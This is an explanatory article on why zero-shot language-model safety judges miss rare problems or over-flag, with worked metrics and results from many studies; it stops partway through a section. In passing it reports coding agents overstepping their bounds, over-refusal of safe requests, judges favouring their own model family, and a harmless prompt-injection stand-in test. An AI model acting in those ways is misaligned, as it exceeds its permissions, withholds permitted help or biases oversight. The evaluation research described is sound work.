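# Majority-class bias in zero-shot language-model classifiers of rare safety problems, and the effect of fine-tuning

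## Using language models to find rare safety problems

A safety classifier is a program that reads text, such as a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and marks whether it contains a particular problem. Developers increasingly use large language models as safety classifiers because these models can work from a written description of the problem and review far more text than people can. Most of the problems developers look for are rare, which makes a poor classifier look accurate. If one conversation in a hundred contains a problem, a program that always returns "no problem" is right 99% of the time even though it never finds a problem.

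Majority-class bias is a classifier's tendency to return the more common label more often than that label occurs. When safety problems are rare, the more common label is "no problem", so the bias makes the classifier miss real cases. Some language models have the opposite bias and flag far too much, which makes the real cases hard to find among the false alarms.

### What the classifier looks for

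Classifiers are often used to find conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic runs a small classifier on active conversations with its chatbot Claude on Claude.ai, and a banner with links to helplines appears when the classifier detects possible suicidal thinking. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can spot the turn at which a contact-centre agent departs from company guidelines, for instance by failing to transfer a customer who has asked for a human. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for replies that comply with a malicious request.

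A positive case is an item that contains the problem, such as a reply with instructions for getting into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. A negative case is an item that does not, such as a refusal to give those instructions. The terms follow medical usage, where a positive test usually indicates a disease.

How rare a safety problem is depends on whether prompts or replies are being classified. Mishra and colleagues gave about 6,000 prompts to seven models and collected 41,944 prompt-reply pairs. About half of the prompts were labeled "malicious" in their source datasets, but only 1,535 of the pairs contained a harmful reply. The prompt and reply labels agreed on 50.46% of pairs, so a classifier that detects harmful prompts well may be nearly useless for detecting harmful replies. Human annotators also disagree about which replies are harmful. In an audit sample of 1,050 pairs, which had a much higher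 share of harmful replies than the full collection, one annotator marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103.

Prevalence is the share of items that are positive cases, so 1,535 harmful pairs out of 41,944 is a prevalence of 3.66%. In live traffic it is often far lower, mainly because most people use chatbots for ordinary things. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of Claude.ai conversations, found severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in 0.076% of them. Even at that rate, a hundred million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases.

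Mishandled conversations are rarer still, because the user has to be at risk and the chatbot has to respond badly. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Slingshot AI, audited 20,000 conversations with the company's mental-health chatbot, Ash. Clinicians confirmed signs of suicidal thinking or self-injury in 80 conversations that the product's safety classifier had missed. The chatbot had offered crisis resources on its own in 77 of those, leaving three known failures in 20,000 conversations.

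Researchers often build test sets with a higher share of positives than occurs in practice, since they would otherwise have to label thousands of items to collect a handful. Yang and colleagues deliberately create violations by replacing 30% of the procedural rules that a simulated agent follows with altered versions, and the resulting dialogues average 3.7 violations in 16.6 turns. This is a sensible way to get enough cases to study, but it means that the mix of labels in a test set may reflect a design choice and have little to do with how often the problem arises.

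### Zero-shot judges and fine-tuned classifiers

A judge is a language model used to evaluate text. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) treat the judge as a model together with its prompt, because the same model can behave differently under different instructions. A zero-shot judge is given instructions but no labelled examples in the prompt and no training on the task.

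Their basic prompt instructs the model to judge whether an assistant's reply to a user promotes or explains harmful behaviour in a way that could lead to physical or mental harm. The model must give a short explanation, then a verdict of "harmful" or "not_harmful" in a fixed format. The user's question and the assistant's reply come at the end of the prompt. A small script extracts the verdict from the model's answer, and the next item goes into a fresh copy of the prompt. Some prompts are much shorter, such as one in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) that contains little more than the question of whether a user's message is safe or unsafe. Neither prompt changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

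A developer can usually get a score from a language-model classifier as well as a label. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), so the developer can compare the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" where the label is due, instead of just taking the likelier word. The developer can then set a threshold and flag everything that scores above it. Stamatis and colleagues obtained a cruder score by running their judge four times on each conversation and counting the runs that flagged it. In their first batch of 10,000 conversations, 576 were flagged at least once, but only 258 were flagged three or more times.

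The judge was the same for both counts, which differ (576 versus 258) only because the auditors changed the threshold for treating a conversation as suspect. Lowering the threshold does not improve how well a classifier separates problem cases from the rest. Poor separation and a threshold set too high are easy to confuse because either can cause missed cases. In a post about people in crisis, OpenAI reported that its blocks had missed some content, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity, and that the company was adjusting thresholds in response. This adjustment works only if the missed content still scores higher than most harmless content.

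Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights. A developer collects items paired with the correct label, sets some aside for validation, and trains the model on the rest. For each item, the training program computes a loss, which is large when the model has given the correct label a low probability, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Mishra and colleagues trained on 29,710 pairs and kept 5,236 for validation. For the generative models among their classifiers, they computed the loss only on the tokens that state the decision. They used the validation pairs to choose a threshold for each classifier and kept it fixed for the test. Yang and colleagues used a much smaller training set, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 1,400 airline examples with reasoning supplied by GPT-5.

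Labelled items carry information that instructions may leave out, especially what the labellers meant by each label. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) tested models on a political science task, sorting attacks by type. For bombings, the best zero-shot model scored 0.95 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms, and the fine-tuned models did about as well. For the leftover category "Unknown", the zero-shot models scored between 0.03 and 0.09, while the fine-tuned models scored 0.61 and 0.65. Reports of bombings usually contain the word "bomb", but no such word marks the reports that human coders labelled "Unknown".

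Two approaches fall between zero-shot prompting and fine-tuning. Few-shot prompting adds a few labelled examples to the prompt without changing the model's weights. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes three to five examples as typical. The other approach is to use a guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which its developer has already trained to flag unsafe prompts or replies. Others can use it as it is or train it further on their own labels.

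A ready-made guard model needs no new examples, but it applies its developer's definition of harm. Biskupski and Kleber found that Llama Guard 3 was poor at recognising text that could damage a brand's reputation. When Mishra and colleagues ran five ready-made safety classifiers on their pairs of prompt and reply, roughly half or more of what each one flagged was safe. They call this setting "zero-shot" because they had not yet trained the models on their own data. But all five had already been trained on other labelled data, so these results are poor evidence about a general model working from instructions alone.

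### Hits, misses and false alarms

People check a classifier by labeling a sample and comparing their labels with its output. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations, this time counting any conversation with signs of suicidal thinking or self-injury as positive, however well the chatbot had handled it. They found six positive conversations, a prevalence of 1%.

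Every item in such a comparison falls into one of four groups. A true positive is a positive case that the classifier flags (the judge had 6). A false positive, or false alarm, is a negative case that the classifier flags (5). A true negative is a negative case that it doesn't flag (the other 589 conversations). A false negative is a positive case that it doesn't flag (none).

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags, here 6 of 6 (100%). Specificity is the share of negative cases that it leaves unflagged, here 589 of 594 (99.2%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are positive cases, here 6 of 11 (54.5%).

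The perfect sensitivity should be treated with some caution because it is based on only six cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from 54.1% to 100%, so the judge could still miss more than four cases in ten. The modest precision is largely due to the rarity of positive cases. OpenAI compares the situation to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a test that wrongly flags only one healthy person in a thousand would produce about ten false alarms for every person who is ill. Sensitivity depends only on positive cases and specificity only on negative ones, so a change in prevalence need not affect either. Precision depends on both groups, so it falls as positives become rarer.

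### A default is not a learned frequency

A zero-shot judge receives one item at a time, and its input contains no information about how common the problem is unless somebody writes the prevalence into the prompt. If the same conversation appears in a batch where 1% of items are positive and in another where half are, the prompt is identical and the model computes the same probabilities. A zero-shot judge that misses rare problems therefore cannot be following the majority class in the batch.

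The judge may default to "no problem" when the text does not settle the question. If problems are rare, "no problem" is also the majority label, so the results look just like those of a model that has learned that problems are rare. In a test set where most items were positive, the judge would still default to "no problem", which would then be the minority label.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026) reports an extreme case. When asked to sort messages into risk categories, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano recognised only 4 of 148 cases of abuse towards a child and labelled almost all the others "No risk". It was right on 97% of the messages that carried no risk. The researchers then added retrieval, which looks up relevant material for each message and puts it into the prompt, and the model recognised 74 of the 148 cases. Since only the input had changed and the cases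 were as common as before, the balance of labels in the test is unlikely to explain the misses.

Models can also flag too much by default. Kath and colleagues summarise work by Zhang (2025) on some older models, which found that Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labelled too little text as abusive, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 labelled too much. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompts. Zhang links the under-labelling to earlier training on datasets made up mostly of negative examples. A model's default may therefore reflect how common positive examples were in its earlier training data, rather than how common abuse is in the text it now screens.

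Fine-tuning on imbalanced labels is different, because there the model does receive the frequencies, in the form of thousands of labelled items. Suppose that a model in training can find no useful clue in the text, and gives every item the same probability *p* of being a problem. If the prevalence in the training data is *π*, the usual loss averages

−[*π* ln *p* + (1 − *π*) ln(1 − *p*)],

which is smallest when *p* equals *π*. In the training data of Mishra and colleagues, where 3.68% of pairs are harmful, a model that gave every pair an even chance would have an average loss of 0.69. Giving every pair a 3.68% chance would cut that to 0.16. A model can thus make a large early gain from the base rate alone, before it has learned anything about what harm looks like. The learned rate then weighs on every doubtful item.

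*TWGuard* (2026) compares two versions of a guard model for Taiwanese content, one trained on data with the natural 7.2% share of unsafe items and the other on balanced data. The version trained on the natural mix had higher precision and fewer false alarms, but slightly lower sensitivity. It also ranked unsafe items above safe ones slightly better overall, so the two versions differed in more than how readily they flagged items.

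A classifier can also learn to favour the problem class when most of its training examples belong to that class. *Bias Ahead* (2026) reports on classifiers for sensitive prompts, meaning prompts that call for care in the reply. Most prompts in one of the training sets, SQuARe, were sensitive. Models trained only on that set had high apparent accuracy, but they leaned heavily towards "sensitive" and failed to recognise harmless prompts.

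## What a confusion matrix shows that accuracy hides

A confusion matrix is a table that counts true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN) separately. Accuracy combines true positives and true negatives into a single count of correct answers. When problems are rare, nearly all the correct answers are true negatives, so accuracy mostly measures how often a classifier labels harmless items correctly.

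### A worked example

Suppose two judges read the same 1,000 conversations, of which 30 contain a safety problem. Judge A flags 8 conversations, 6 of them correctly. Judge B flags 60, 24 of them correctly. The last column of the table shows the results for a program that always answers "no problem".

| | Judge A | Judge B | Always "no problem" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems flagged (TP) | 6 | 24 | 0 |
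| Problems missed (FN) | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| False alarms (FP) | 2 | 36 | 0 |
| Harmless and unflagged (TN) | 968 | 934 | 970 |
| Accuracy | 97.4% | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| Sensitivity | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Precision | 75% | 40% | undefined |
| Prediction bias | −73% | +100% | −100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0 |

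Judge A has the highest accuracy but finds only 6 of the 30 problems. Judge B finds 24, yet it is less accurate than the program that never finds any. Judge B misses 18 fewer problems than Judge A but raises 34 more false alarms, and accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss leaves a suicidal user without help and a false alarm takes a reviewer two minutes to check, most developers would prefer Judge B.

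### Prediction bias

Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2025), in *LLM Sensitivity Challenges in Abusive Language Detection*, measure a model's lean by comparing how many items it flags with how many it should have flagged:

prediction bias = [(TP + FP) − (TP + FN)] / (TP + FN)

Judge A flags 8 conversations when 30 have the problem, so its prediction bias is (8 − 30) / 30, or −73%. Judge B flags twice as many conversations as have the problem, so its prediction bias is +100%. When the problem is rare, a negative prediction bias is called majority-class bias.

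The usual F1 score can fail to show this bias. Zhang and colleagues give an example with ten texts, half of them abusive. One model labels all ten harmless. Another correctly labels three of the five harmless texts and four of the five abusive ones. Both have an F1 score of 67% on the harmless class, but their prediction biases for the abusive class are −100% and +20%.

Prediction bias can also hide errors. Its formula simplifies to (FP − FN) / (TP + FN), so each false alarm cancels out one miss. A judge that flagged 30 harmless conversations and missed all 30 problems would have a prediction bias of zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure ignores whether individual items are classified correctly, and they report F1 alongside it.

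Prediction bias also can't fall below −100%, but a judge that flagged all 1,000 conversations would score +3,233%, so one result with heavy over-flagging can dominate an average over several datasets. The value also depends on which label the formula is applied to. Judge A's −73% for "problem" becomes +2% for "no problem", because the same 22 conversations are a small share of 970.

### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

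Two closely related measures give problem cases and harmless cases equal weight, however rare the problems are:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is the share of problems that a judge flags minus the share of harmless items that it flags. It is zero for a judge that flags both at the same rate, such as one that guesses at random or never flags anything. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so the two measures rank judges in the same order.

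Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that developers should choose judges by this measure. They have a particular use in mind, which is comparing how often different models misbehave. If a share *x* of a model's replies contain a violation, the judge will report a share

*y* = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*).

When two models' true rates differ, their reported rates differ by J times as much. A true gap of ten percentage points shrinks to 7.6 points with Judge B and to 2 points with Judge A. J is the same whichever label counts as positive. It also stays the same when the share of problems in the test set changes, provided that the judge's two error rates hold steady. Accuracy, precision and F1 all depend on that share.

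In one company test set, 8.3% of replies contained a safety violation. One judge found 76% of the violations and had a specificity of 85%, while a stricter judge found 57% and had a specificity of 92%. The stricter judge scored higher on both accuracy and F1, but the first scored higher on balanced accuracy, by 0.81 to 0.75.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices between three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that ranked the models best in 75% of the choices, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. But the simulation drew each judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than chance. Real judges are rarely that bad, so the advantage of balanced accuracy could be larger or smaller in practice.

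Balanced accuracy gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, which can be the wrong choice. A judge with 20% sensitivity and perfect specificity has a balanced accuracy of 0.60, and so does a judge with perfect sensitivity and 20% specificity. On the 1,000 conversations, the first would flag 6 and the second 806. Judge B has a high balanced accuracy of 0.88, but 36 of its 60 flags are wrong. Collot and colleagues advise people to look at the confusion matrix as well, and concede that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision or raise more false alarms. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software that looks for early cancer in the oesophagus, warns that balanced accuracy may overstate clinical usefulness for the same reason.

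They acknowledge two other limits. Their argument assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate on every model's replies, which is false if the judge scores models from its own family more leniently. And when a label has more than two values, balanced accuracy weights every value equally, so a category with only a few doubtful examples can shift the overall score.

Using J to compare models creates a further problem when violations are rare. In another example from Collot and colleagues, a strict judge finds 20% of violations and raises no false alarms. A looser judge finds 25% and wrongly flags 2.5% of harmless replies. J is slightly higher for the looser judge (0.225 against 0.20), so they call it the better one.

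Suppose, though, that we want to compare two models with true violation rates of 1% and 2%, using 10,000 replies from each. The looser judge would flag about 273 replies from one model and 295 from the other, a gap that chance alone would often produce. The strict judge would flag about 20 and 40, a gap more than twice the typical chance variation. J measures how much of the true difference appears in the flag rates, but it doesn't account for the noise that false alarms add.

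### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement between two labellers, here a judge and a human. It discounts the agreement that they would reach by chance:

kappa = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree. *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their own usual rates. Judge B agrees with the correct labels on 95.8% of conversations. It flags 6% of conversations, and 3% are actually positive, so *P*ₑ is 0.06 × 0.03 + 0.94 × 0.97, or 91.4%, and kappa is 0.51.

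Researchers disagree about whether kappa suits rare problems. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with signs of psychosis, uses kappa rather than F1 on the grounds that most labels were likely to be negative and that kappa is robust to this imbalance. Its three judges had kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 against a human consensus. Collot and colleagues reject kappa because it can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even for a judge that does well on that class.

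A judge that always answers "no problem" gets a kappa of zero, however rare problems are. But a useful judge's kappa depends heavily on prevalence. If Judge B kept the same sensitivity and specificity, its kappa would be 0.76 in a test set where half of the conversations contained a problem, 0.51 where 3% did, and 0.11 where 0.3% did. *AdversaBench* (2026), which describes an automated search for prompts that make models fail, notes that people usually call values above 0.8 strong and values from 0.6 to 0.8 moderate. Those labels mean little unless the prevalence is known. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa for this reason.

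A low kappa shouldn't be dismissed as a side effect of rarity, though. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their bounds, compared model judges with human labellers. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 on a category about reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two categories where violations were very rare. The paper largely attributes the negative scores to rarity because raw agreement was high.

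Rarity can shrink kappa towards zero, but kappa turns negative only when a judge flags real cases at a lower rate than harmless ones. With *N* items, kappa's numerator is 2 × (TP × TN − FP × FN) / *N*², and J's numerator is the same TP × TN − FP × FN, so the two have the same sign. Suppose a human marks one violation in 100 items and the judge marks a different item. They agree on 98% of the items, but kappa is −0.01 because the judge missed the only violation and flagged a harmless item. One case is weak evidence about the judge's overall performance.

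### Strict threshold or weak separation

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human perception, offers a way to estimate how much of Judge A's low sensitivity comes from a strict threshold and how much from weak separation. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes it, an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The evidence for positive cases forms one bell curve and the evidence for negative cases forms another. The theory summarises the observer with two numbers:

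*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*FA*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*FA*)]

*H* is the share of positive cases flagged and *FA* is the share of negative cases flagged. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. *d*′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, so a larger value means better separation. *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres. A positive *c* means the observer flags fewer cases than it would with the threshold at the midpoint.

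Judge A has a *d*′ of 2.0 and a *c* of 1.9, compared with 2.6 and 0.5 for Judge B. Judge A is much stricter and separates the two groups somewhat less well. If its developer loosened the threshold until Judge A raised as many false alarms as Judge B, the formulas predict that it would find about 18 of the 30 problems instead of 6. On that estimate, Judge A misses 12 of the 18 extra problems that Judge B finds because of its strict threshold, and the other 6 because of its weaker separation.

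The estimate assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which may not hold for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested how well three small models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones on factual questions. If the curves were equally wide, a plot of z(*H*) against z(*FA*) would have a slope of 1, but the measured slopes ran from 0.52 to 0.84. With a slope of 0.6, Judge A would find about 13 problems after the change, not 18. One confusion matrix can't show which figure is right, because it records the judge's results at only one threshold.

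Scores can show whether a different threshold would let Judge A match Judge B. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that reporting only a verdict discards most of the ranking information in the token probabilities behind it. With a score for every item, a developer can try every threshold and plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If Judge A's curve passed through Judge B's position, lowering A's threshold would be enough to match B, but if the curve ran below that position, no threshold would be.

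Some providers don't reveal token probabilities. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether judges notice when an edit changes the right verdict, instead asks each judge for a graded score and then chooses the cut-off. A judge that uses only a few of the available grades will give a coarse curve, but every judge can be compared on the same terms. Chen and colleagues point out that comparing two judges at their default settings means comparing arbitrary points on two different curves, and they prove that the judge with the better detection figure can be worse overall.

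The area under a curve summarizes it in one number. For an ROC curve, the area is the chance that a randomly chosen problem scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. This measures separation and does not depend on the threshold in use. A judge could rank every problem above every harmless conversation, for a perfect area of 1, and still answer "no problem" every time. Cacioli makes the general point that two models with identical areas can have very different thresholds and need different remedies.

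Changing the prompt is a less predictable remedy than changing a threshold, because it may alter the scores themselves. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. All 13 models had a lower *c* under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering, with averages of 0.30 and 0.55. The effects on *d*′ were smaller and less consistent. Clearer instructions also made the models more likely to refuse, without reliably improving how well they separated safe from unsafe requests. This is indirect evidence about judges, because refusing a request is a different task from labelling one. Three of the models were also tested on no more than 30 requests each.

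### A real matrix: judging unethical counselling

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. Its founders say that using it to sell products is unethical. Kong and Moon (2025), in *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople*, asked five models to apply it to selling ten products, from diamonds to cigarettes, and collected 150 replies. Two researchers labelled 62 ethical, because the model had refused, and 88 unethical, because it had gone along with the request. Each model then classified every reply, in one word, as ethical or unethical. GPT-4o's answers were as follows.

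| | Judged ethical | Judged unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical replies (62) | 58 | 4 |
| Unethical replies (88) | 81 | 7 |

GPT-4o flagged 7 of 88 unethical replies (a sensitivity of 8%) and 4 of 62 ethical ones (6%). J is about 0.02, so at this setting the judge barely distinguished the two groups. Its precision was 64%, but random flagging would have done nearly as well, since 59% of the replies were unethical.

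Most replies here were unethical, but GPT-4o labelled only 11 replies unethical, a prediction bias of −87.5%. It favoured the less common label, "no problem", so "majority-class bias" is the wrong name for this error.

The prompt probably explains much of the result. Kong and Moon asked the models only whether a text was ethical or unethical, without mentioning counselling. Friendly advice on selling diamonds doesn't look wrong to a reader who hasn't been told which ethical rules apply. Kong and Moon then told the models to reflect on the purpose and ethical use of motivational interviewing before answering. The table gives each model's results with each prompt.

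| Model | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% → 69% | 6% → 3% | 0.02 → 0.66 |
| GPT-3.5 | 41% → 81% | 23% → 63% | 0.18 → 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 6% → 56% | 24% → 69% | −0.19 → −0.14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8% → 25% | 40% → 45% | −0.32 → −0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% → 14% | 40% → 81% | −0.32 → −0.67 |

GPT-4o now found 61 of the 88 unethical replies, and its false alarms fell from 4 to 2. A looser threshold can't reduce false alarms, because it only adds flags. The prompt must have made the model better at distinguishing unethical replies from the rest, most likely because it specified what the human labellers had meant by "unethical".

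GPT-3.5 shows the opposite pattern. Its flags rose from 50 to 110, but the share of replies it flagged rose by about the same amount for ethical and unethical replies. J stayed at 0.18, and *d*′ hardly moved (0.52 before and 0.54 after). The model labelled more replies "unethical" without getting better at distinguishing them from ethical ones. Its accuracy nevertheless rose from 56% to 63% and its F1 score from 0.52 to 0.72, because most of the replies were unethical and so most of the extra flags were correct. Kong and Moon count these gains as an improvement in detection.

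The other three models flagged ethical replies at a higher rate than unethical ones, before and after the change. The ethical replies were refusals, and many mentioned misuse, cigarettes or alcohol, while the unethical ones were often cheerful sales advice. The models may have been reacting to the alarming words. Lowering the threshold for a model like this would mostly add false alarms.

### Labels with more than two values

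*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) reports a small pilot in which a judge labelled 54 outputs from three models. The tests were harmless stand-ins for attacks, such as a web page containing an instruction to output the word "BLUE". The judge's prompt included the expected behaviour for each item, which is more help than a judge usually gets. The judge was also one of the three models tested, so 18 of the outputs it labelled were its own.

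The judge matched Reynolds's safety-risk label on 39 of the 54 outputs (72.2%), but on none of the 11 that Reynolds had labelled as carrying a risk. Giving every output the most common label would have produced 43 matches (79.6%). The pilot shows that a judge can agree with a human on most outputs without labelling any of the risky ones correctly. It can't establish how often such judges fail, because the 54 outputs came from only 18 test items and Reynolds was the sole human labeller.

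The label behind these figures evidently had more than two values, such as several levels of risk, and a match required the exact value. A two-by-two table with no true positives, 11 misses, 4 false alarms and 39 true negatives would have a kappa of −0.12, but Reynolds reports 0.14. If Reynolds marked an output as high risk and the judge marked it as moderate, the comparison counted as a failure even though the judge's label also indicated a problem.

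The reported kappa implies that the judge gave at least 4 of the 11 risky outputs a label other than the most common one. The judge's sensitivity to risk of any level may therefore have been well above zero. Reynolds has published the labels for each output, so readers can build a proper two-by-two table by deciding which values count as positive and recounting.

Accuracy can also make a judge look better than it is when a label has more than two values. The pilot's task-success label had three: success, partial success and failure. When Reynolds had other models judge the same outputs, the best of them, Mistral Small, matched 77.8% of these labels, while always answering "success" would have matched 66.7%. Mistral Small never used "partial success", the correct label for 11 of the outputs.

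## How often zero-shot judges miss problems, and when they flag too many

Zero-shot judges both miss problems and flag harmless items, often within a single test. Some miss most of the problems, some flag most of the harmless items, and several flag too many items while still missing most of the problems.

### Four judges of human-rights answers

*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) put 1,124 questions about human rights to four chatbots. One question was whether a state may accept a death-row prisoner's offer to take part in medical experiments. Two of the researchers labelled the answers as aligned with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, partially aligned or misaligned. Both labelled a sample of 270 answers, and they agreed on 82% of them.

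About a quarter of the answers were misaligned, so the problem was not rare. Four models judged the answers. The main test left out partially aligned answers, which raised the misaligned share to a third. The table gives the results for a zero-shot prompt that mentioned principles such as dignity and non-discrimination.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | Fanar-C-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
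| Misaligned and flagged (TP) | 986 | 900 | 869 | 110 |
| Misaligned and missed (FN) | 112 | 198 | 229 | 318 |
| False alarms (FP) | 252 | 195 | 153 | 16 |
| No verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,119 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 82% | 79% | 26% |
| False-alarm rate | 11% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| Prediction bias | +13% | 0% | −7% | −71% |

Raad and colleagues write that every judge except GPT-4o-mini missed violations more often than it raised false alarms, with every prompt. Their counts support this only for Grok and Fanar. Gemini's misses and false alarms were almost equal in number with this prompt, and with a shorter one it raised 224 false alarms and missed 189 violations.

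Fanar, a Qatari model, missed twenty misaligned answers for every false alarm with this prompt and about fourteen with the shorter one. Its actual record is worse because a safety filter on its API blocked a third of the requests, including 61% of the misaligned answers and 20% of the aligned ones. Fanar therefore flagged only 110 of all 1,098 misaligned answers (10%).

The blocks do, however, help identify misaligned answers. If every blocked request had counted as a flag, Fanar would have caught 71% of the misaligned answers with a false-alarm rate of 21%, and J would have risen from 0.25 to 0.50. It is therefore worth checking which items have missing verdicts before dropping them from an evaluation.

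Raad and colleagues set aside 711 partially aligned answers, for which neither verdict is fully right. How each judge labelled them shows its leaning more directly. GPT-4o-mini labelled 62% of them misaligned, Gemini 55%, Grok 47% and Fanar 9%. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt narrowed the range of these rates but did not change the judges' order.

### Judges that accept faulty feedback

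*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied feedback that language models wrote on school students' faulty Python programs. Human experts labelled about 6,000 comments from six models and found 7.5% invalid, for example because they proposed a wrong fix or referred to code that wasn't there. Fourteen models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the comments. Their prompt included one worked example, so the test was not strictly zero-shot.

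The paper calls valid feedback "positive". If invalid feedback is the positive case instead, the paper's true negative rate becomes sensitivity and its true positive rate becomes specificity. Most judges had a sensitivity below 25% and a specificity above 96%. At least a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all 14 judges.

Jain and colleagues call this "agreeableness bias", but reluctance to reject is only part of the problem. If a judge with exactly 25% sensitivity and 96% specificity reviewed 1,000 comments, 75 of them invalid, it would catch 19 invalid comments and wrongly reject 37 valid ones. Its 56 rejections would fall modestly short of the correct 75. The bigger weakness is that two-thirds of those rejections would be wrong.

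Gemini 2.5 Pro had higher sensitivity (53.5%) but the lowest specificity of the 14 (83.8%). It would reject about 190 of the same 1,000 comments, more than twice the number that are invalid. Its *d*′ works out to about 1.1, the same as for the judge in the example, so it had a looser threshold but was no better at separating valid from invalid comments.

The researchers propose two corrections for estimating what share of each model's feedback was valid. One is a "minority veto", in which all 14 judges vote and a comment counts as invalid if at least four reject it, a threshold they chose by checking against the human labels. Compared with a majority vote, the veto raised sensitivity from 19.2% to 30.9%, with a specificity of 95.5%. It was also less affected by missing verdicts, which made up nearly 10% of the total.

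With the veto, the largest error in any model's estimated share of valid feedback was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. The estimate is good even though detection is poor, because the two kinds of detection error nearly cancel in the total. On the 1,000 comments, the veto would miss 52 of the 75 invalid ones and wrongly reject 42 valid ones.

The second correction estimates the judges' error rates along with the quality of the feedback. It applies the formula that Collot and colleagues use for reported violation rates to each model-judge pair. With 14 models and 14 judges, there are 196 observed rejection rates and only 42 unknowns: each model's share of invalid comments, and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. Even so, the observed rates alone don't determine the unknowns, because the formula could give the same rates if every model's share of invalid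 comments were somewhat higher and every judge somewhat more lenient.

Human labels for a few models remove this ambiguity. The fitting procedure penalises departures from the labelled values, weighting the judges' sensitivity ten times as heavily as their specificity. With labels for five models, the largest error averaged 1.2 points, down from 15.8 with no labels.

The method, like the argument of Collot and colleagues, assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model. It also corrects only the total number of conversations that went wrong, so it doesn't help a developer who needs to know which ones they were.

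*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found a similar bias in some judges of trivia answers. It modeled each judge as reaching the right verdict with some probability and guessing otherwise, then estimated how often a guessing judge would label the answer "correct". The estimates were 69% for GPT-4 Turbo, 90% for Llama 3 70B and 19% for JudgeLM-7B.

These estimates are rough. Thakur and colleagues also report that the judges closest to human opinion tended to reject right answers more often than they accepted wrong ones. With a leniency of 90%, Llama 3 70B would do this only if more than nine in ten of the answers were right.

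### Judges that flag harmless conversations

*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,123 conversations with the companion chatbot Replika, taken from screenshots that users had posted on Reddit. The models assigned each conversation to one of nine categories, eight of them harmful, using a prompt that included example conversations. An annotator had labelled 1,658 of the conversations (78%) harmful and 465 harmless.

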